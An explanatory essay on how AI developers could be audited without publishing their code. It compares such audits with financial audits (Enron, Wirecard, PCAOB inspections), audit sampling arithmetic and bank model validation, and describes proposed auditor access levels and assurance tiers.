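# Auditing AI developers without exposing their code: lessons from financial, bank and industrial audits

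## The proposal to audit how AI is built rather than its code

In an audit, an independent party systematically checks whether an organisation's claims or conduct meet stated criteria, then gives a written opinion. Listed companies have their accounts audited every year. The accountant examines confidential contracts and bank records but publishes only a few pages of conclusions. Since about 2016, a number of engineers, lawyers and former financiers have proposed much the same arrangement for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An outsider would check how a company builds, tests and releases its systems against written rules or good practice. The program code and the model could stay closed, or mostly closed. The idea has obvious appeal for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they keep most details of those models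 private.

### What an audit consists of

An audit involves the auditor, the audited company, and the people who rely on the result, such as investors, customers, insurers or a regulator. Most of the process exists for this last group. A company could ask its own staff to find its weaknesses, but it brings in an outsider because other people have reason to doubt its account of itself.

The auditor works from criteria, the written rules or standards that settle what counts as passing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines AI auditing partly by the requirement that these criteria be set before the examination. Evidence may come from records, interviews, site visits or tests. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the company met the criteria, and states how much confidence the evidence supports. "Limited" assurance rests on less evidence than "reasonable"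 assurance. In finance, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, managers first certify claims about the company's figures and its internal controls (its own rules, approvals and checks against error). The auditor then reviews those claims against standards from a separate body. An AI developer might similarly claim that it tested a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and that a named executive read the results before release. An auditor would ask for the test logs and the sign-off.

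Who employs the auditor matters too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audit as a management function that reports directly to the board and has, in principle, unrestricted access to internal information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, do not consider it independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. Much of the debate is therefore about how to give independent auditors access closer to what internal auditors have.

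An audit differs from several things that resemble it:

- **A test** measures the product. An engineer crashes a car, or puts ten thousand questions to a model. An auditor may run tests, or may only check that the company ran them properly.
- **A certificate** is the document that some bodies issue after a successful audit or test. It usually records a pass, and its value depends on the scope of the work behind it.
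- **A government inspection** rests on legal powers to enter, demand and punish. A private auditor normally has whatever access the contract grants.

The audit discussed here is a *process* audit, which examines how a company does and records its work. A developer that faithfully followed poor rules could pass with a dangerous model, and one with disorganized records could fail even if its model were harmless.

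### What "code" means at an AI developer

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. In conventional software, it determines what the program does, although even experts often struggle to predict a program's behaviour by reading it. At an AI developer, the source code is mainly the software that trains, tests and serves the model. The training software runs data through the model and adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs improve, so the same software produces a different model when given different data. The weights determine the model's behaviour, and nobody can read them the way they would read a program.

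*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) described a limit of source-code review for legal oversight before large language models existed. The source code of a machine-learning system shows a reviewer which learning method the programmers used, but it doesn't contain the rule by which the system decides, because that rule emerged from the data.

"Code", used loosely, also includes the training data, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message), and safeguards such as filters that block certain requests and answers. These change often. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a looser filter threshold can change what a deployed system does even if the weights stay the same. Some leaks would also do more harm than others. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards,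 which would do much more harm than a leaked system prompt.

What an auditor can see therefore needs a finer vocabulary than "with code" and "without code". The usual one comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*:

- **Black-box access**: the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees the outputs.
- **White-box access**: the auditor can also examine and work with the weights and the model's internal activity, and can train the model further. Intermediate arrangements go by the name of grey-box access.
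- **Outside-the-box access**: the auditor sees the material around the model, such as documentation, training data, source code, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

Source code and documentation both count as outside-the-box access. An auditor could have all the training code without ever querying the model, or have the weights without seeing any of the code. Usage varies slightly. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count training data as part of white-box access.

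Each kind of access supports different conclusions. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, because evidence from queries clearly comes from the system being audited and the same test still works after the developer changes its methods. They concede that such tests cannot establish whether a developer follows best practice. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs to test, and that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study the filters separately from the model. They argue that deeper access permits much more scrutiny, and experiments with planted flaws provide evidence about how much more auditors find.

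Casper and colleagues also report that Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a fair point about the source code of a trained model taken alone, and Kroll's group had made a similar one. But the point does not apply to weights, training data or internal test records, which are what an auditor of a modern developer would mostly want.

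### The public, a bound auditor, or nobody

A company can disclose a secret to everyone, to an auditor bound by confidentiality, or to no one. Much of the argument about AI audits is mistaken because people treat objections to publication as objections to any disclosure.

Kroll and colleagues give the standard case against publishing code and data. Tax cheats who know which entries trigger an investigation will change those entries. A lender's formula may be a legitimate trade secret. The data behind a decision may be private, and the law may forbid its release. These are good reasons not to publish the material, but much weaker reasons not to show it to one examiner who faces a penalty for disclosing it. Their other argument, that source code is hard to read and does not contain the learned rule, applies to the examiner as much as to the public.

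There are established ways to disclose information confidentially. Brundage and colleagues list work on company premises or on monitored devices, contractual liability for leaks, and the "clean teams" used in mergers, whose members see a rival's confidential data but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Some risk remains, because several AI companies may share one auditor, who may carry knowledge from one company to another. Even if a developer shows its program or model to nobody else, cryptographic methods can prove certain facts about it.

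### The case for auditing the process

Supporters of process audits argue that every additional person or machine with access to a developer's trade secrets or model weights is another route for a leak. In their view, much of what outsiders want to know concerns the company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, who could overrule a bad result, and what happened after the last incident. Auditors can settle such questions through records and interviews, without taking a copy of the model. Supporters add that boards, lawyers and accountants already know the method from finance, and that the same rules can apply to many companies, which keeps the cost bearable. Buyers and insurers can then use the auditor's opinion without employing their own machine-learning researchers.

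The argument about conduct seems the strongest of these, because querying a model cannot reveal that a manager shortened a test to meet a launch date. The argument about cost has weaker support, since advocates offer estimates rather than records of actual spending. The argument about familiarity also deserves some caution. The NTIA text quotes the accounting firm PwC praising financial reporting as a "valuable skeleton" for AI accountability, but PwC sells audits and so has a commercial interest in that view.

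The best-known academic version comes from Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, a group of twenty authors from universities, government bodies and industry. They had in mind self-driving cars, medical devices and automated trading rather than general-purpose chatbots. Their complaint was that dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI had done little practical work, and their remedy was an audit with three components:

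1. An assessment of risks before anyone puts the system into use.
2. An audit trail, modelled on the flight recorder of an aircraft, that captures what the system did and in what circumstances, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses.
3. Adherence to the rules of each jurisdiction and industry in which the system operates.

Experts and other interested parties would turn laws and best practices into rules that a company either complies with or doesn't. The auditor would stand between the company's intellectual property and the public. Insurers could enforce the system by refusing to cover companies without an audit, and courts could do so by treating the audit as part of the expected standard of care. Government agencies could also enforce it. Falco and colleagues cite as a precedent the US accounting principles of 1973, which the securities regulator made mandatory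 for listed companies in under 18 months.

The proposal covers more than paperwork, since its flight recorder logs the behaviour of the actual system. It describes audited accounts as trustworthy "with the exception of malfeasance and fraud", citing Enron as an example. This is a large exception, because people need an audit most when the company has a motive to mislead them. The proposal also acknowledges that AI auditors were not legally liable for false findings at the time, and that the framework still needed testing on real systems.

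Ryan Carrier, one of the twenty, runs the organisation that has gone furthest in writing such rules, an interest the paper declares. He worked in finance for 25 years, most recently at his own hedge fund, before founding the charity ForHumanity in 2016. Its *Independent Audit of AI Systems* sets out rules that volunteers drafted and the charity licenses to auditors and consultants. The auditor certifies compliance or reports non-compliance, with no partial pass, and remains liable for the report. ForHumanity says it uses pass-or-fail rules because vague criteria push a cautious auditor to presume failure.

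The rules have three levels. A SHALL is a requirement. A SHOULD is a recommendation, which a company can satisfy by following it or by documenting that it has accepted the risk and why. A MAY is a free choice that the company only has to record. This flexibility is sensible in a rulebook meant for both hospitals and small software firms, but it affects how much assurance a certificate provides. If testing a model with its safeguards removed were a SHOULD, a developer could skip the test, document why the risk was tolerable, and pass. Yes-or-no rules also suit some subjects better than others. An auditor can check whether an executive signed a form, but whether testers tried hard enough to break the model usually has no yes-or-no answer.

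In *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, an interview by Pondering AI, Carrier describes audits that run from a system's design to its retirement, because an auditor who starts at deployment has missed the choice of data. He says a firm may advise a client or audit it, but not both, and cites Arthur Andersen, which did both for Enron, though he accepts that the client pays the auditor. He also reports that corporate buyers have begun to ask suppliers about bias, data protection and controls before any law obliges them to, which is plausible but rests on an advocate's observation.

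*Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, also gives process audits some support. It argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. Its goal is procedural regularity, which means that the operator made each decision under announced rules, applied consistently. The same policy must govern every decision, and the operator must fix and record that policy before knowing whom it will affect. Anyone with the policy and the inputs must be able to reproduce the result, and no interested party may control any random element.

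The worked example is the US diversity visa lottery. Publishing the lottery's code would not show that it produced this year's winners, since an operator could run the draw repeatedly until a favoured name came up. The remedy is to build the system to generate proof as it runs, for instance through a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope submitted before the draw.

Kroll and colleagues do not endorse auditing by documents. They use the word "audit" for black-box testing and for the review of computer logs, and they rate black-box testing the weakest method. They consider testers better placed when they can see the code. They also want accountability built into the design from the start, which an auditor who arrives later cannot supply, and they insist that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. Similarly, an auditor may confirm that a frontier developer followed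 its release procedure exactly and still not know whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model.

### A financial model with deep access

The most detailed recent proposal models AI audits on financial audits but does not assume that the auditor can work at a distance. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, wrote it with many co-authors. He founded the non-profit AVERI, which promotes audit standards but performs no audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Several of his co-authors, however, work for organisations that assess AI models.

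As Brundage and colleagues define it, a frontier AI auditor is an outsider who rigorously checks whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Like the process auditors, they are interested in the organisation as a whole. An auditor might correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal model with wider permissions and weaker filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a true finding about one part of a company that misleads people about the whole company.

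How much access an auditor needs depends on how much confidence readers of the opinion require, and the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on that basis. The dates in the table are forecasts from January 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
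| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Runs private tests for dangerous capabilities; makes limited attempts to break the safeguards; interviews key staff | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; part of the training data; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests; looks for hidden abilities; confirms that the audited model is the deployed one; compares policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
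| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; internal safety communications; a right to examine any system, process or decision | Monitors continuously; reviews major decisions as they happen; searches for undisclosed training | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; weights, data and deployment settings; full access for several independently selected teams | Verifies the hardware itself; inspects sites unannounced; offers rewards to whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

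The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch negligence or selective reporting of favourable test results, but still assumes that the company is not deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, the auditor assumes a well-funded opponent who will cheat at every opportunity.

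The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates, described as very uncertain, are \$300,000 to \$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, \$1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

This scale is a problem for the simpler version of the proposal, because an audit of documents and interviews alone would not reach even AAL-1, where the auditor at least tests the system. Brundage and colleagues equate the accountant's "reasonable" assurance with AAL-2, which involves a partial view of the model's internals. The levels list weights, logs, training data, computing records and staff, but source code would be covered only by the general right at AAL-3 to examine any system. On this view, a developer could withhold its source code from the auditor for some time without much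 loss, provided it gave access to much else.

The proposals also differ on who should pay the auditor. Carrier would let the client pay, as long as the auditor gives the client no advice. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-3 auditors to be paid from another source, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. They wanted progress on alternatives to client fees by the end of 2026.

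Older industries have tried most of these arrangements, and AI companies and online platforms have begun to try some of them. Audits of a bank's risk model, a diesel engine and a chatbot can be compared by what the auditor saw, which criteria the auditor used, who paid for the audit and what the auditor missed. The last is the hardest to establish, because a missed fault usually comes to light only through a scandal, a whistleblower or a researcher who planted it.

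## Company accounts: how a financial audit works and where it fails

Financial auditing, the usual model for AI audits, is more than a century old. Its failures are unusually well documented because they tend to end in bankruptcy and court cases. International and US standards agree on the main steps.

### From accepting the client to signing the opinion

Before taking on a listed company as a client, an audit firm checks that it is independent of the company and trusts the managers enough to work with them. Members of the audit team may not own the client's shares. The firm also asks the previous auditor whether it had disputes with the company. A letter sets out the scope of the work and management's duty to hand over any records the auditor requests. In the US, a committee of the company's board hires the auditor, but the company pays. A field experiment with factory inspections has tested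 how much this arrangement matters.

The auditors next work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. They read board minutes and contracts, interview managers, and follow an order through the company until it becomes an entry in the books. Standards tell them to presume a risk of fraud in revenue, and to assume that senior managers can override the company's own checks. A common planning formula is:

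audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk for the pump maker's sales at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the auditor finds that the controls are useless, control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor must do enough extra testing to cut detection risk to about 6%. The inputs are judgements, so the formula mostly helps auditors decide where to spend their time.

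Auditors also have to decide how large an error must be to matter. An error is *material* if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors set a threshold in money, often about 5% of pre-tax profit, or €5 million on a profit of €100 million. They plan their tests around a lower figure, perhaps €3.5 million, because several smaller errors can add up. Some errors matter at almost any size, such as one that turns a small loss into a profit. AI audits have no obvious equivalent to this threshold. An error of one percentage point in a model's score on a coding test is probably immaterial, but the same error in how often the model helps someone build a weapon might be material.

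The auditor next tests the company's internal controls, because a company that checks its own entries well needs less checking from outside. One of the pump maker's controls might require a manager to approve every payment above €10,000. The auditor follows one payment through the system to see that the control exists, then takes a sample of payments and looks for the approval behind each. Auditors treat accounting software similarly. They check who can change the program and whether somebody tested and approved each change, and they recalculate some of its results themselves, but they seldom read its source code. This is the closest that a financial audit comes to "auditing without code". It works largely because the auditor knows what the right answer should be, which is rarely true of the output of a large AI model.

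Figures can be wrong even when a company has good controls, so auditors also test the transactions themselves. An auditor can expose invented sales by starting from the sales ledger and looking for the order, delivery note and payment behind each entry. Starting from the ledger does not reveal a debt that someone left out, because there is no entry to check. To find omissions, the auditor starts from suppliers' invoices or delivery notes and looks for the matching ledger entry. Someone auditing an AI developer's incident log would have the same difficulty, since checking a sample of logged incidents would not reveal those that staff never logged.

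A reply from an outsider is better evidence than a document from the client. Auditors therefore ask the company's banks, and often its customers, to confirm what they hold or owe. The auditor has to control both the request and the reply, or the client can forge either. Kahn (2020) interviewed Brian Fox, a former accountant, for *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*. Fox says that standards require auditors to verify both the balance and the authority of the person who replies, but that auditors very rarely check that authority. He admits that he never checked an address that a client provided. Fox founded a company that sells an electronic confirmation service, so he has an interest in describing the older methods as weak.

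Finally, the auditors add up the errors, ask the managers to correct them, and form an opinion. They give a clean opinion if they conclude that the accounts are fair in all material respects, a qualified opinion if they make an exception for a particular matter, and an adverse opinion if they conclude that the accounts as a whole are misleading. If they cannot get enough evidence to judge, they "disclaim", which means that they give no opinion.

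By this point the auditor has seen contracts, bank statements, payroll, board minutes and lawyers' letters about pending cases. The public gets the accounts and a report of a few pages, which in many countries now describes the matters the auditor found most difficult. The working papers, which record each test and its result, stay with the audit firm, although regulators and courts can demand them.

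### What 59 clean approvals can show

Suppose the pump maker made 20,000 payments in a year, each requiring a manager's approval. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that all of them were properly approved. If 5% of all the payments lacked approval, each pick would have a 95% chance of being in order, and the chance that all 59 were in order would be 0.95^59, or about 0.048. That chance would be even lower if more than 5% lacked approval. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the payments lacked approval. The smallest sample that supports this conclusion is 59, because with 58 the chance would be 0.051, just above the 5% limit. The total number of payments hardly matters, and 59 would also be enough for two million.

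If the sample contains one deviation, the auditor needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion. At a deviation rate of 5%, the chance of finding at most one deviation among *n* payments is 0.95^*n* + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n*−1), which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 93. The auditor should decide on the sample size in advance, because extending the sample after finding a deviation gives the company a second chance to pass. If the auditor checks 59 payments and extends the sample to 93 whenever the first 59 contain one deviation, the probability of passing a company whose true rate is 5% rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

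The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The auditor selects the items at random. If the client chooses them, the calculation means nothing.
- The list is complete. Payments that bypassed the system cannot turn up in the sample.
- The auditor can judge each item right or wrong. A signature is either there or not, but whether the manager read the document before signing is harder to establish.

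Even when these assumptions hold, a company with a true deviation rate of 1%, well within the limit, would produce a clean sample only about 55% of the time. If one of the 20,000 payments was fraudulent, a sample of 59 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Sampling works well for checking whether people routinely follow a rule, but it is unlikely to catch a single deliberate exception. At an AI developer, it would suit the many small decisions, such as those on requests for access to the weights. Major releases are few enough for an auditor to read the file on every one.

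### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts through partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about the partnerships and had advised Enron on how to account for them. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of this accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took the specialist off Enron matters. Enron paid Andersen about \$52 million for 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

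Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to ask questions, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its roughly 85,000 staff. Deeper access would have done little to prevent the audit failure, because Andersen already had most of the relevant facts and had too much to lose by acting on them.

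Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Audit firms may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and chief executives must personally certify the accounts. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. This second opinion is the kind of process audit that many people now propose for AI. The Act added it to the existing audit of the figures, so these companies need both.

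The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, supervises the PCAOB. Listed companies and securities brokers fund the PCAOB through a fee, so audit firms do not choose or pay their own inspectors.

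### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company listed in the country's leading share index. It claimed to hold large sums in accounts in Asia to settle balances with partners that processed payments in countries where it had no licence. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee between 2016 and 2018 as proof of money at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, according to Financial Times reporting that Kahn summarizes. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held such an account there. If EY had written to the right office at the bank and insisted on a reply, it would probably have uncovered the fraud years earlier.

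In 2019 Wirecard said that the money had moved to the Philippines. KPMG, an accounting firm brought in for a special investigation, could not confirm that the money existed, and the Philippine banks eventually told EY that the account statements were fake. Wirecard disclosed EY's discovery on 18 June 2020. Its shares lost two-thirds of their value within half an hour (DW, *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing*, 2020). According to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, the company announced four days later that the €1.9 billion was missing. It filed for insolvency the same week.

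The Italian food group Parmalat had used the same trick before its collapse in 2003. It had its auditors send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of Parmalat's own lawyers.

Martin Wambach, a special investigator for the German parliament, later searched EY's files, including 40,000 emails. According to the Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, he found that the auditors had missed signs of fraud in the 2014 to 2016 audits and had relied on executives' spoken assurances on key questions. In the 2018 audit, EY's data was not detailed enough to check individual transactions with the Asian partners. EY appeared to have verified the revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee, who were outsiders on paper but part of the arrangement EY was supposed to be checking.

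A study for the European Parliament, *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case*, lists five lines of defence against corporate fraud, starting with internal controls and the supervisory board, and concludes that all five failed in some way.

The penalties came late and were fairly small. In March 2023 Germany's audit regulator found breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits. It fined EY €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other "public-interest" clients (Auditor Oversight Body, 2023). Seven more auditors avoided a ruling by giving up their licences. According to PYMNTS, the regulator later reviewed EY's opinions and called them "objectively inaccurate". EY disagreed with the findings but did not contest the decision in court.

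Civil claims could cost EY much more. Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion, and heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ordered EY to give the administrator access to its files. Investors have had less success. A Bavarian court ruled in early 2025 that their claims against EY did not belong in a joint test case, leaving the Federal Court of Justice to decide the question, according to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025).

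### What the inspectors of auditors find

The PCAOB's best-known measure of audit quality is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the audit firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. The CAQ, the US audit profession's own body, points out that the accounts may still have been correct. The rate therefore does not measure how many accounts were false.

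In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). They had visited 171 firms the year before (PCAOB, 2025). The rates below for 2024 and 2025 come from Jha, and those for 2023 come from Thomson Reuters. The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their US firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

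| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | – | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | – | 76% | 58% |

Even after the improvement, inspectors judged that nearly one in four of the audit opinions they examined lacked proper support. The rate varied widely between firms. In 2025 it was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, but 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms by size (Flook, 2026).

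The improvement may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025 if the earlier trend had continued, but the actual rate was 8%. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's latest fall at 1 in 14,000. It suggests, while conceding that this is speculation, that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The calculation also assumes that each year's audits are comparable, but inspectors choose many of them because they look risky, so a change in selection could also shift the rate. Outsiders cannot determine the cause because the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

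The suspicion has a political background. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to \$362 million, CFO Dive reported. Disciplinary cases fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to about \$17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

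The PCAOB is still operating. In November 2026 it approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 that includes an overhaul of its inspections. It also approved a \$350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and \$350m budget for 2027*).

### The expectation gap

Auditors offer reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or from fraud. Fraud is harder to find, according to auditing standards, because people forge documents and collude to hide it. Many investors nevertheless assume that the main purpose of an audit is to catch fraud. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects and what auditors promise the *expectation gap*. The dispute dates back to at least 1896, when an English judge described the auditor as a watchdog, not a bloodhound, in a ruling on the falsified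 accounts of a cotton mill.

EY defended its work on Wirecard by saying that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud." This is generally true, but it is a weak defence here, because confirming a bank balance is among the first things a trainee auditor learns, and the German regulator found breaches of duty. When a profession keeps reminding people of the limits of audits, its members can easily blame poor work on those limits.

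The gap between what an audit checks and what people think it checks would probably be wider for AI than for company accounts, because users may assume a chatbot is safe when the audit only checked procedures.

### What AI developers' records lack

Double-entry bookkeeping helps financial auditors because it records every transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. A company that invents a sale must also invent what it received in return, such as cash or a customer's debt. At Wirecard, the €1.9 billion supposedly held at banks and about half of the reported revenue did not exist, according to PYMNTS. The false income needed matching false assets, which a bank could deny holding. An AI developer's test records have no matching entries, so an engineer could delete an embarrassing result without creating a discrepancy elsewhere in them. Computing records might partly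 fill this gap, since every training or test run uses machine time and an auditor could look for hours that no declared run explains.

Accountants can also ask outsiders who have their own records and usually no reason to lie. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing an AI developer rented, and an outside testing group could confirm the results it reported. But if a developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud provider to ask, and no outsider has records for many of the most important claims, such as how a model behaved in an internal test.

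Accounting rules took decades to write, and although they leave room for judgement, two accountants will mostly agree on what counts as revenue. AI researchers have no such agreement on how much testing is enough to rule out a dangerous ability. Accounts also describe a year that is over, whereas deployed AI systems keep changing. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which could happen within days or weeks.

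Finally, accountants face inspections, fines and lawsuits, though these can be slow and uneven. AI auditors mostly face none of these, and states are only beginning to license them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need a large staff. In a statement on its 2026 budget, the PCAOB counted more than 500 inspectors, who only check other people's audits. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of audits in nine industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues recommend that private firms audit AI developers' governance and security under public oversight, but that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals. They estimate that this could take hundreds of government employees in a jurisdiction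 as large as the US or the EU.

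## Bank models: how supervisors check models whose code is secret

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price securities and to estimate how much their traders could lose. A lending model might take in an applicant's income and debts and return a 3% chance of default. Banks keep these models secret, but supervisors expect somebody to check them. Checking a bank model is more like auditing an AI than auditing accounts is, because nobody can look up the right answer when the model produces its estimate.

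In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the founding US text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures deposits, replaced it with a shorter and looser document that leaves out generative AI. SR 11-7 still describes the method more fully.

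The agencies distinguished two ways a model can do harm. It may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. A bank would make the second mistake if it built a model from the records of salaried borrowers and then applied it to the self-employed, and nobody would find that mistake by reading the code.

### Validators inside the bank and examiners above them

The bank itself does most of the checking. The central principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally not have built the model or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They need enough skill to follow the mathematics and enough standing to overrule the people who want the model. If they find serious faults, the bank should not use the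 model until they are fixed, or use it only under tight limits.

The bank's internal auditors then check the validators, without repeating the validation. They look at whether it happened on time, whether the bank's list of its models is complete, and whether staff followed the procedures for updating the models.

The outermost layer of review is government examiners. At the largest banks, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have long kept teams that each work on one bank all year. These resident examiners can ask for any record, including a model's code and the validators' reports, and they must keep what they learn confidential. The code of a model built in-house is therefore secret from the public but not from the validators or the government. Examiners mostly review the bank's own validation and seldom rebuild a model themselves. Over years at one bank, they learn it in detail, but they may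 also become reluctant to confront people they see every day.

### The three parts of validation

Validators first check a model's *conceptual soundness*, or whether its design makes sense. They read the developers' documents and ask why the developers chose this method, these variables and this data. If all the loans in the data date from boom years, the model may be useless in a recession. Validators also run the model with different inputs. In a *sensitivity analysis*, they change an input slightly and see how far the output moves. If an extra \$500 of income cut an applicant's estimated chance of default from 9% to 3%, the model would probably be unstable. They also try extreme values to find where the model breaks down.

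*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the bank puts the model to use. Staff check that the incoming data is still accurate and that the code does what it should. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to let only approved people change the code and to log every change. They singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to problems. Staff also benchmark the model by comparing its estimates with those of other models, and they track how often loan officers override it. Frequent overrides often mean that the model needs revision.

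The third part, *outcomes analysis*, compares predictions with what happened. If a bank makes 1,000 loans with an estimated 3% chance of default, about 30 should default. Sixty defaults would be strong evidence against the model if the loans were independent, but a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once, so the validators would have to look into the cause. Loans also take years to default, so the agencies recommended early-warning measures alongside the slower comparison. For example, a bank might count the payments borrowers miss in their first few months.

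Outcomes analysis requires the least access of the three. Someone with the model's predictions and the actual results can do it without seeing the model.

### Back-testing a trading model

Trading models suit this kind of check best, because results arrive every day. *Value at risk* (VaR) estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a set level of probability. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is \$10 million, its model predicts a loss above \$10 million on 1% of days. A day with a larger loss counts as an *exception*. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average (250 × 0.01).

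The actual number depends partly on luck. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. The chance is 8.1% for no exceptions and 6.7% for exactly five. An accountant who samples payments relies on the same arithmetic.

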